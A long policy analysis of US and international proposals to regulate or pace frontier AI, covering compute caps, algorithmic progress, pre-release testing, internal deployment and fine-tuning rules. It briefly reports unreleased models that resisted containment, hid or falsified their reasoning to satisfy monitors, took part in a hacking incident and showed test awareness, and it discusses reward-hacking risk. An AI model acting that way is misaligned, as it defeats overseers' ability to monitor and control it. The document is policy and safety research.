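The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, responded to the Sanders and Casar bill in September 2026 with a statement from its president, Daniel Castro. ITIF argues that AI's benefits "are already tangible" while many of the worst risks "remain speculative". It says more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower families' costs, and that a ban would give up much of this because of predictions about what AI might become. ITIF wants safety research, testing and security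 work to continue alongside development.

Even a temporary ban could do harm. Dario Amodei (2026) predicts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He runs Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in the forecast, but he also writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If the forecast is even roughly right, a ten-year halt would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented.

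But the tangible benefits in ITIF's comparison come from systems that already exist. The benefits lost to a ban on superintelligence would mostly come from future systems, and those benefits are predictions too. ITIF's argument is much stronger against a loosely defined ban. If Reason is right that S. 5493 would outlaw systems that companies are developing today, the losses would be close to certain. Under a narrow ban, people would have to weigh a delay in uncertain benefits against an uncertain harm that might be permanent.

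ITIF also says that China would not stop if the United States did, so a ban would give China a strategic advantage. President Trump takes a similar view. According to Roll Call, he told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He added that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". If so, it could presumably halt development for a while without losing its lead.

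In response to the China objection, the sponsors say their bill would require the new department to seek international agreements banning superintelligence. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) proposes pausing American AI research and development first, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race. So even an advocate of a pause doubts that the United States should continue one alone indefinitely.

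This objection applies less to release rules, because a company waiting for permission to sell a model can keep improving it. Release rules also spare researchers the problem of vague definitions, since a release usually has a date. Researchers could work and publish without asking permission, which would avoid a conflict with constitutional protection of publication.

Rules written early may also target the wrong thing. Amodei says that Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws because it feared that early legislation would impose pointless paperwork while "missing the most crucial sources of actual risk". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risks depends on how developers build AI, including what safeguards they use and whether they are willing to hold a model back. On this view, a law should improve developers' choices rather than forbid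 development.

Some people who worry about superintelligence also rejected the Sanders and Casar bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit for taking the subject seriously but that "a more measured approach is necessary". He did not describe one in the remarks Roll Call quotes. Three weeks earlier he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, so he does support some government action on AI companies.

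### Punishing harm after it happens

The least restrictive alternative to a ban is to let developers build and release what they like and hold them responsible for any damage. Anthropic argued for something close to this in 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of very large models to take safety precautions before training. A letter quoted in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments* recommended "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement" because catastrophes were still hypothetical and developers were still working out the best precautions. Under its proposal, the law would punish companies that caused a catastrophe.

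Liability doesn't stop harmless research, and it lets the people who know the system best choose the precautions. It works if the developer can pay for the damage. A company worth $10 billion can't lose more than $10 billion, so liability gives it no more reason to avoid a trillion-dollar disaster than a ten-billion-dollar one. Liability also requires a court to enforce it, and there would be none if a superintelligence took control of the state.

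The Trump administration's stated policy also avoids binding rules before release. Quartz (2026) contrasts Trump's executive order, which relies on voluntary measures, with Anthropic's newer position. By June 2026 the company was saying it was time for "more serious and binding regulation of AI".

### Testing before release

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets out the rules the company now wants. They would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but only if the developer earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The developer would have to test its models for catastrophic risks, publish the findings and hire at least one independent evaluator to review them. The government could block dangerous deployments and impose fines that increased with repeated violations.

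Under this plan, a developer would have to test and disclose, but it could release a model without a licence or an official's prior approval. The Sanders and Casar bill would require that approval.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, nevertheless accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That answers the complaint about bureaucracy, but the comparison makes AI testing seem more reliable than it is. Unlike driving examiners, AI evaluators have no agreed pass mark, and a model may do much more after release, when users add scaffolding.

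OpenAI has published a blueprint for federal rules that includes severe-risk evaluations, outside audits and a "procurement gate", which presumably means agencies would buy only from companies that complied. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint's apparent list of obligations is a sequence with unstated prerequisites. An audit requirement, for instance, doesn't achieve much until somebody has decided what auditors should check.

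The main bill of this kind in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the announcement of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model moved Trahan to support an earlier draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the act requires outside evaluators to assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk. The act requires licences for the evaluators but not for the models.

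### Stopping a particular model

Anthropic also circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could stop a particular model, but only after proving to a federal court that it was dangerous. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes what the Commerce Department would have to show:

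- The risk is foreseeable and imminent.
- It involves more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- It comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

No other agency or official could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would have to tell Commerce about an imminent risk within 72 hours. But they could certify themselves as qualified, and the laboratory they were checking could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

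Suppose an evaluator concludes on Monday that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The evaluator has until Thursday to tell Commerce, whose lawyers must then prepare their own case. According to Hashim, the judge would decide "without deference" to either Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. If the developer had published the model's parameters on Wednesday, a blocking order could not retrieve copies already downloaded.

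Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He said the bar can't be so high that the government never uses the power, and compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent dangers at work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that mistakes with advanced AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should stop the model first and argue afterwards. He notes that under the workplace safety law, a judge can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. Drafters could copy that provision and make the order expire within days unless Commerce proved its case, which would limit both the danger and the opportunity for abuse.

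Cimino's defence of the thresholds is weaker. He correctly says that they come directly from California law. But California uses them to define the risks that developers must plan for and report, while Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government may intervene. A model likely to cause $900 million of damage would not meet them, however strong the evidence. Anthropic has promised to revise the draft's provisions overriding state laws and says it is time to re-evaluate the thresholds.

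The government has already restricted particular models without a law written for the purpose. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* introduces the episode by imagining a country with a large drug industry but no drug licensing, where a company warns that its own cancer cure is lethal at a slightly higher dose. Mowshowitz thinks the improvised restriction damaged relations with allies and would prefer a formal power that companies could quickly challenge in court.

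### Models that stay inside the laboratory

The main objection to drawing the line at release is that a company could build a superintelligence without releasing it, while the public saw only older products. A release rule might encourage this, since a company could avoid the tests by not releasing its best model.

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described the companies' internal debates to her. They said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely.

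One option under discussion is to reserve future leading models for internal use and let outsiders benefit through products in fields such as science and mathematics. This could preserve some of the benefits that ITIF fears losing. An Anthropic mathematician has already presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old, using an unreleased version of Claude. But unreleased models also carried out the Hugging Face hack, and a rule requiring tests only before release would not yet have required testing those models.

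"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of a recent model to allow more security work. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

### Inspecting internal use

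Supporters of free research can reply that a law could require companies to report on internal use and admit auditors without banning any experiment. California's SB 53 already does part of this by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and send summaries of those assessments to the state, normally every three months. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other leading developers already followed.

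Federal law could go further. The House discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act included incident reports, whistleblower protection and penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Whistleblower protection matters especially for internal use, because employees may be the only people who see it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles that Amodei proposed for legislation in November, including placing evaluators inside companies with access like an employee's. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic suggest that this is practical, at least when the company cooperates.

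Reporting duties work less well when the company decides what counts as an incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that the European duty has key limitations, and that regulators will have to interpret it in light of its purpose to keep cases like the Hugging Face hack from going unreported. It cites two further incidents that came to light later, involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and an Australian government health portal.

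Embedded auditors would depend less on the company's account, but its models could still mislead them. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version of it to satisfy human monitors. An auditor who read every log might therefore still miss a model's real plan. Auditors would also need to watch the work continuously, because a laboratory can change how it uses a model in an afternoon.

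An audit also doesn't stop anything by itself. If an evaluator found agents designing a successor that nobody could control, a law that regulated only release would give officials no violation to act on. Anthropic's draft would let a court block a model's use as well as its release. Hashim also credits it with provisions on containment failures and automated AI research. But automated research is not among the three sources of risk that Stanciuc lists as grounds for blocking a model, so Commerce might have to wait until an escape was imminent.

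Amodei no longer relies on release rules alone. In the passage Lifland quotes, he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but another of his five principles is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. This limit would restrict development inside the laboratory and would be as hard to measure as any other limit on acceleration.

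## Does limiting computation limit capability?

Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, disclosed this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) on 4 December, four days after Amodei proposed his speed limit. Outsiders had usually guessed higher. Kaplan says this is because better methods have contributed more to recent gains than extra computation has, so the size of a training run reveals less about a model than it used to. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, he thinks a developer that put no limits on its own research could stay at the frontier without any single run passing 10²⁶.

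This matters most for the higher thresholds. SB 53's duties begin at 10²⁶ FLOP. Aguirre's proposed cap of 10²⁷ is at least ten times the computation used to train any of those models, so it would have allowed all of them. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ would probably have prohibited the best of them.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying computation. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. Suppose Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods save a factor of three. Matching it would still take 10²⁶, which would keep 1,000 H100s busy for more than three years.

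Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. A government could therefore limit the computation used in any single training run, or the total that researchers have for experiments. Most proposals limit single runs, but progress in methods may depend more on the total.

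### Measuring the model instead of the run

Kaplan was replying to Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) had suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss, and promise not to pass each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any post-training, so a lower loss is better. Unlike a limit on FLOP, a limit on loss would account for algorithmic progress. If a new optimiser let a company reach the limit with a tenth of the computation, it would still have to stop there.

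Kaplan finds loss useful in research but doubts that it would work as a limit, partly because it doesn't measure what post-training adds. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on AECI, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss might therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the stronger model.

Companies could also make their models' measured loss worse while giving up almost nothing, since customers don't pay for low loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that assigned zero probability to the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its measured loss would be infinite on any text containing one. Auditors would catch that trick, but probably not all the subtler ones.

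Kaplan also worries that a limit on pre-training would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. 机器之心 reports that among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pre-training did better in Anthropic's automated audits for misaligned behaviour. Kaplan calls this finding preliminary, and the model with the best result was also the most aware that it was being tested.

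He would keep loss as an early warning and track three other things: how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the figures. These measures suit a company deciding when to slow down, but a law based on them would face familiar problems, because nobody can test a model's capabilities before training it, and METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic showed how hard it is to quantify the speedup in research.

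### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by collecting results from many models, calculating how much improvement the extra training computation should have produced, and attributing the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate productivity growth.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared how well hundreds of language models predicted text and found that the computation needed for a given result fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and a different group of colleagues, December 2025) found a fall of about sixfold a year. It combined many benchmarks to place models on one scale, then compared their positions with their training computation. Epoch AI, a research group that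 tracks AI trends, uses the same method for its capabilities index. Benchmarks test finished models, so the sixfold figure probably includes gains from post-training that the threefold figure leaves out.

Even sixfold may be too low for 2026. If outsiders have overestimated how much computation Anthropic uses, they have attributed to computation some progress that came from better methods. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also finds that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, though more reinforcement learning may explain much of the acceleration.

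These rates determine how long a limit on clusters would last. If the computation needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, the work of *N* chips fits on one chip after this many years:

log *N* / log *r*

MIRI would let owners keep up to sixteen H100s outside monitored sites. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, a single H100 could do what sixteen do today after 2.5 years, or after 1.5 years if it grows sixfold. Inspectors would then have to keep track of individual chips. The limit on training runs would remain effective somewhat longer. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be trained within the 10²⁴ limit after 4.2 years at threefold growth or 2.6 years at sixfold.

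Both calculations assume that methods would keep improving at the same rate under a treaty. Supporters of a cap can reply that the cap would also slow the research that improves those methods.

### Whether a cap would slow the research

Peter Barnett of MIRI tested this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) by looking at how much computation past discoveries took. He listed 36 pre-training improvements that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used. For each one, he went back to the original paper, added up the operations for every model the researchers had trained, and recorded the speed of their hardware if they reported it.

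Scher draws on this study for evidence that eight H100s were enough for about half of these improvements. Training the transformer and all the comparison models in the paper took roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which sixteen H100s could do in about 42 minutes. Nine of the improvements were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so they needed almost no training, though researchers sometimes needed many chips to test them. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are "unlikely to dramatically slow" progress in methods.

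Barnett's totals leave out unpublished failed experiments, discoveries that companies kept secret, and much of the later work that persuaded companies to risk an expensive run on a new idea. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to use them sparingly, so they may have used much more computation than they needed. He expects that under a cap they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that need less computation.

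Among improvements that took significant computation, the total used also rose about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If these trends continued to 2028, the median improvement would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A researcher with sixteen chips would be far behind by then, unless the growth mostly reflects bigger budgets.

A limit on single runs might hardly restrict these experiments. On the assumptions used for MIRI's draft, a company with 100,000 H100s could do about 310,000 runs of just under 10²² FLOP in a year. Each would be too small to need approval under the training rules, although inspectors would be monitoring the site. Only the research ban in Article VIII would stop the company from using these runs to develop much better methods.

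The company could then save its discoveries for later. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang, in which researchers keep finding better methods that the rules stop them from using at full scale. Once somebody relaxes or breaks the limit, capability could jump most of the way back to where it would have been. Thieves could also take the methods to a country outside the agreement. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Anthropic makes a similar objection to limits on pre-training. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome such a limit, as long as the later jump doesn't do more harm than the delay does good. They would much prefer to combine it with a limit on research into pre-training methods.

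OpenAI may have accidentally built up an overhang of this kind. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the company's pre-training loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. One possible cause is that AI has begun to speed up the research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) favors a more mundane explanation, in which OpenAI failed to enlarge its pre-training runs for two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once along with more computation. If so, the lack of larger runs did little to stop researchers from finding improvements. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) adds that measures of the models' capability did not accelerate to match, so the size of the jump depends on the measure used.

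### Gains that appear only at large scale

The best argument that a cap would slow progress comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to account for an estimate that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but at small scales they couldn't find most of that gain.

The researchers began with ablation experiments, in which they removed one improvement from a model at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements they tested saved less than half the computation. Together, the improvements made a small transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Even with generous estimates from other studies for methods they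 didn't test, such as better data, the total efficiency gain was less than 100 times.

The team then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at a low standard of accuracy to 29 times at a higher one. If that trend continues to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, an early transformer has an advantage of 352 times. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text adds a factor of 3.7 at that budget. With smaller improvements included, the total gain is a factor of 3,360, and these two changes account for 88% of it if each doubling counts equally. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, better methods might have cut the computation needed by only a factor of 20 over the whole period, less than the improvement in hardware.

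These results are sensitive to small errors because the team had to extend its trend lines a very long way from the experiments, where the largest transformer had 29 million parameters. Ho and colleagues had searched their historical data for methods whose advantage grows with size and found the effect negligible. Gundlach and colleagues compared the designs directly, which is better evidence that the effect exists, but their estimate of how large it is depends on the extrapolation.

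If most algorithmic improvements help more at larger scales, a cap on computation limits the gains from them as well as the size of models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new design is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer capped at 10²⁰ would gain only 10% from it. Researchers might overlook the design, since a 10% gain in a small experiment is easy to dismiss, and some designs could look worse than the old ones until somebody tried them at a larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect that limits on computation could slow both the discovery of better methods and their use.

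*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts the extreme case in a formula, where *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is training computation:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

With *T* fixed at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds none. If capability worked this way, a cap on training would eventually limit it without any policing of research.

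But a cap prevents these gains only if it is low enough. If the advantage in Davidson's example grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in size, it is already about threefold at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. The 352-fold advantage that Gundlach and colleagues calculate is for a run that sixteen H100s could finish in nine and a half days. So if these figures are right, developers could have gotten nearly all of the transformer's historical benefit within MIRI's limits, which would restrain only methods that become useful at still larger sizes.

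Another possible explanation for the results, raised in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is that researchers found methods suited to large runs because companies kept making their runs larger. If so, researchers under a cap would look for different methods, and the past would be a poor guide to how fast they would find them.

Some evidence points to substantial gains at small sizes. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could do in about three hours, better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 times in six years. Patel and Han used ten fairly easy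 benchmarks and warn that the results are noisy. Still, Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and credited better data with a factor of three at most, so they may have missed the largest source of progress available to someone with very few chips.

The next table applies the same formula to each estimate. The rates for Patel and Han and for the smallest runs come from spreading their totals evenly over the years.

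| Estimate | Size of run | Yearly saving | Until one chip does the work of sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Various | 6 times | 1.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Various | 3 times | 2.5 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 2.1 times | 3.7 years |
| Patel and Han | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.9 times | 4.4 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.3 times | About 10 years |

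The last row gives governments the most time, but it probably doesn't apply to the clusters that MIRI would leave unmonitored, because sixteen H100s do 10¹⁶ operations in less than a second. The rows above it are more relevant to runs of days or weeks on such a cluster, and in all of those rows a fixed limit on cluster size would stay effective for less than five years.

### Experiments or ideas

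How much a shortage of computation would slow researchers depends on whether they mostly lack ideas or the means to test them. Tadepalli's formula for a laboratory's progress, labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45, gives the two inputs almost equal weight. If a government cut research computation tenfold and nothing else changed, progress would fall to about 35% of its former rate, and the laboratory would need 6.6 times as much labour to make up the loss. AI agents could perhaps supply that labour, but they run on chips too, so a strict limit on all of a company's computation would restrict the agents as well as their experiments.

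*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of computation that companies spend on making AI more capable, rather than the size of individual runs. In its example, research on capabilities falls from 66% of a company's computation to 20%, while serving customers takes 51%. By Tadepalli's formula, that would slow progress to about 58% of its former rate if labour stayed the same. The limit would restrict experiments directly, which a cap on single runs does not. But officials would have to decide which experiments count as research on capabilities, much as they would under Article VIII.

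Davidson doubts that methods requiring large training runs would slow automated research much. He guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months by comparing new methods with recent ones at roughly the size they train now. Training runs grow little in that time, so growth in computation can't account for much of the improvement the companies record. He asks companies to publish these measurements because outsiders can't check his guess without them.

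Even those measurements would come from researchers with enormous clusters. The recipes that Patel and Han tested have the same drawback, because a method that works in a three-hour run may have taken a thousand chips to discover. A laboratory could separate the computation needed to discover methods from the computation needed to use them by limiting one team, including its AI agents, to sixteen chips for a year while another team used as many as it wanted. Both teams would then train a model with 10²² FLOP, as would a third team using the methods known at the start.

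If the confined team's methods had cut the required computation by two-thirds, research would continue at about its historical pace under a cap, and governments that wanted the cap to last would have to restrict research too. If the confined team had cut it by only a quarter while the unconfined team cut it by two-thirds, limits on chips would already prevent most of the progress that restrictions on research would target. The sixteen-chip limit would then last nearly ten years, and supervising researchers would be much harder to justify.

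## Can fine-tuning, distillation and combined models cross the line?

A limit on chips or training runs mainly slows the creation of new models. Developers already have very capable models and can improve them with little or no further training. A law that covers only large training runs would miss most of this work.

### What developers can add to a finished model

Reinforcement learning gives a model problems whose answers a computer can check, lets it make many attempts, and adjusts its parameters to make the successful ones more likely. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that this alone had raised the V3 base model's score on a 2024 mathematics contest for strong American school students from 15.6% to 71%. The company later disclosed that the run had used 512 chips for about 198 hours. Under the chip-speed assumptions in MIRI's draft, that is up to 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a tenth of V3's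 pre-training compute. The true figure was probably lower, because chips work inefficiently while a model writes its attempts.

Distillation can take even less compute. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, also in January 2025, fine-tuned an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions with reasoning written out by Google's Gemini. Its score on the same contest rose from 27% to 50%. The training took 26 minutes on sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored. It used about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1/400 of the amount at which MIRI's monitoring would begin.

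Muennighoff's team then made the finished model reason for longer, without changing its parameters, by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The score rose to 57%, which is only two more correct answers on a 30-question contest. DeepSeek got a larger gain from longer inference, also without changing parameters. It had its trained model answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised the score from 71% to 87%.

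Giving a model tools or combining several agents also leaves the parameters unchanged. In July 2025 xAI reported that its Grok 4 model scored 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, and 39% when it could run code and search the web. A version in which several agents worked in parallel and compared answers scored 44%. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a team of Claude agents did 90% better than a single agent on its internal test of research tasks. Such teams were expensive to run because they used about fifteen times as much text as an ordinary chat.

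Adding agents doesn't always help. In December 2025, Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT compared single agents with several kinds of team. The best team improved results by about 81% on financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts at once. On planning tasks where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors involved a problem with a clear score and many ideas to try in parallel. It doesn't show how much of the agents' success came from teamwork.

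The ideas behind these techniques are not new. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed the techniques then in use and estimated that most improved a model more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, while fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Developers have since made several of these techniques a routine part of building a model.

### How three laws treat modified models

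The European Union, California and New York all have rules for modified models. These rules determine who must test a model or report on it, but none forbids modifying one.

In Europe, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's general-purpose model doesn't usually take on the duties of its provider, the company legally responsible for it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at fine-tuning that uses more than one-third of the original model's training computation. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, this fraction is only a rule of thumb, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the company doesn't know how much computation the original took, the guidelines use a third of a fixed figure instead.

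The rule of thumb is a poor guide to that underlying test. The Qwen model that Muennighoff's team used had taken roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train, so the one-third threshold would be about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The team nearly doubled the model's score on a hard contest with about 1/47,000 of that threshold. A regulator could still call the change significant, but a company that relied on the threshold would not have expected it.

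Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the one-third rule applies only to outsiders. When the original provider trains its model further, before or after release, the law treats the result as the same model, however much computation the provider uses, and the provider's existing duties continue. An outsider who becomes a provider is responsible only for the modification. Under the AI Act's recitals, computation spent on generating artificial training data also counts towards a model's total. This closes one loophole, in which a developer has a model write its attempts as ordinary inference, fine-tunes it on the successful ones and reports only the short final run.

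California and New York both set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, counting compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how New York adopted California's definition when it amended its RAISE Act, a law on safety reporting by leading AI developers. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

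The act, as published by the New York State Senate, seems to leave a gap when two companies train the same model. Suppose one company uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and another uses 2 × 10²⁵ for post-training. The finished model is a "frontier model" because the total is above 10²⁶. But the act defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on the model, and neither company fits that definition. A court might decide that the second company had in effect used the first one's computation, but the wording doesn't make this clear.

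Scaffolding doesn't count toward the total in either state. New York's act still addresses it indirectly, because its definition of catastrophic risk can include harm from a model combined with other software if the model materially contributed. Developers must also publish a new report before they deploy a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. The larger companies decide in their published safety frameworks how much modification requires a new report.

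New York briefly had a rule on distillation too. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the original act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation for distillation cost more than $5 million. A March 2026 amendment removed this clause. The clause would have covered a large company making a smaller version of its own best model, but probably few others. Muennighoff's team used about seven chip-hours, which would have cost a few tens of dollars to rent.

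A bipartisan US Senate bill, introduced in August 2026 and still in committee, would restrict who may copy a model's abilities. According to PolicySoup's *S. 5252 (119th) Legislative Design*, the bill's purpose is to prevent foreign adversaries from extracting key technical features of closed American models. That purpose wouldn't cover an American start-up that distilled an American model, or anyone who distilled an open-weight one.

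### One model under four rules

Suppose a company has pre-trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It then trains the model with 9 × 10²² FLOP of reinforcement learning on scientific problems, and links 1,000 copies with scaffolding that lets them divide up a project, check one another's work and carry on for weeks.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the pre-training would be illegal if it happened after the treaty took effect, because it is thirty times the limit. If the model is older than the treaty, the company may keep it. The reinforcement learning is then just below the post-training limit, but large enough to need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Sixteen H100s could do it in 66 days, so a company that didn't want to seek approval might try to do it unobserved.

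The draft has no specific limit on linking the copies. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes those that don't change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. Scaffolding appears to be excluded too. A thousand copies would probably need more than sixteen H100s, so the company would have to run them at a declared site, where Article VII requires continuous checks on how the chips are used. But these checks are mostly meant to detect hidden training. Article VII lets officials restrict chip speeds and connections to distinguish "permitted inference from prohibited training".

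Scher and colleagues explain that inspectors can tell much more easily whether somebody is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. In August 2025, they thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough for this to matter much. That assumption is much less safe for a treaty signed now, because METR found that AI probably explains most of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

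Article I's broader ban on developing superintelligence "by any means" could apply, because the draft treaty defines AI as a computational system, which could include 1,000 linked copies. If those copies together could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, running them would be illegal, but nothing in the rules on training would alert inspectors beforehand. Officials might also treat inventing better scaffolding as restricted research. The categories listed in Article VIII concern training and chips, but the commentary says the ban should also cover advances in inference algorithms.

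In the European Union, the company could do all of this. Its model was already above the 10²⁵ threshold, and the company still has to assess serious risks. If an outside firm did the post-training, it would use 0.3% of the original computation, about a hundredth of the share that would normally make it a provider. The scaffolding involves no training, so it doesn't count toward that share.

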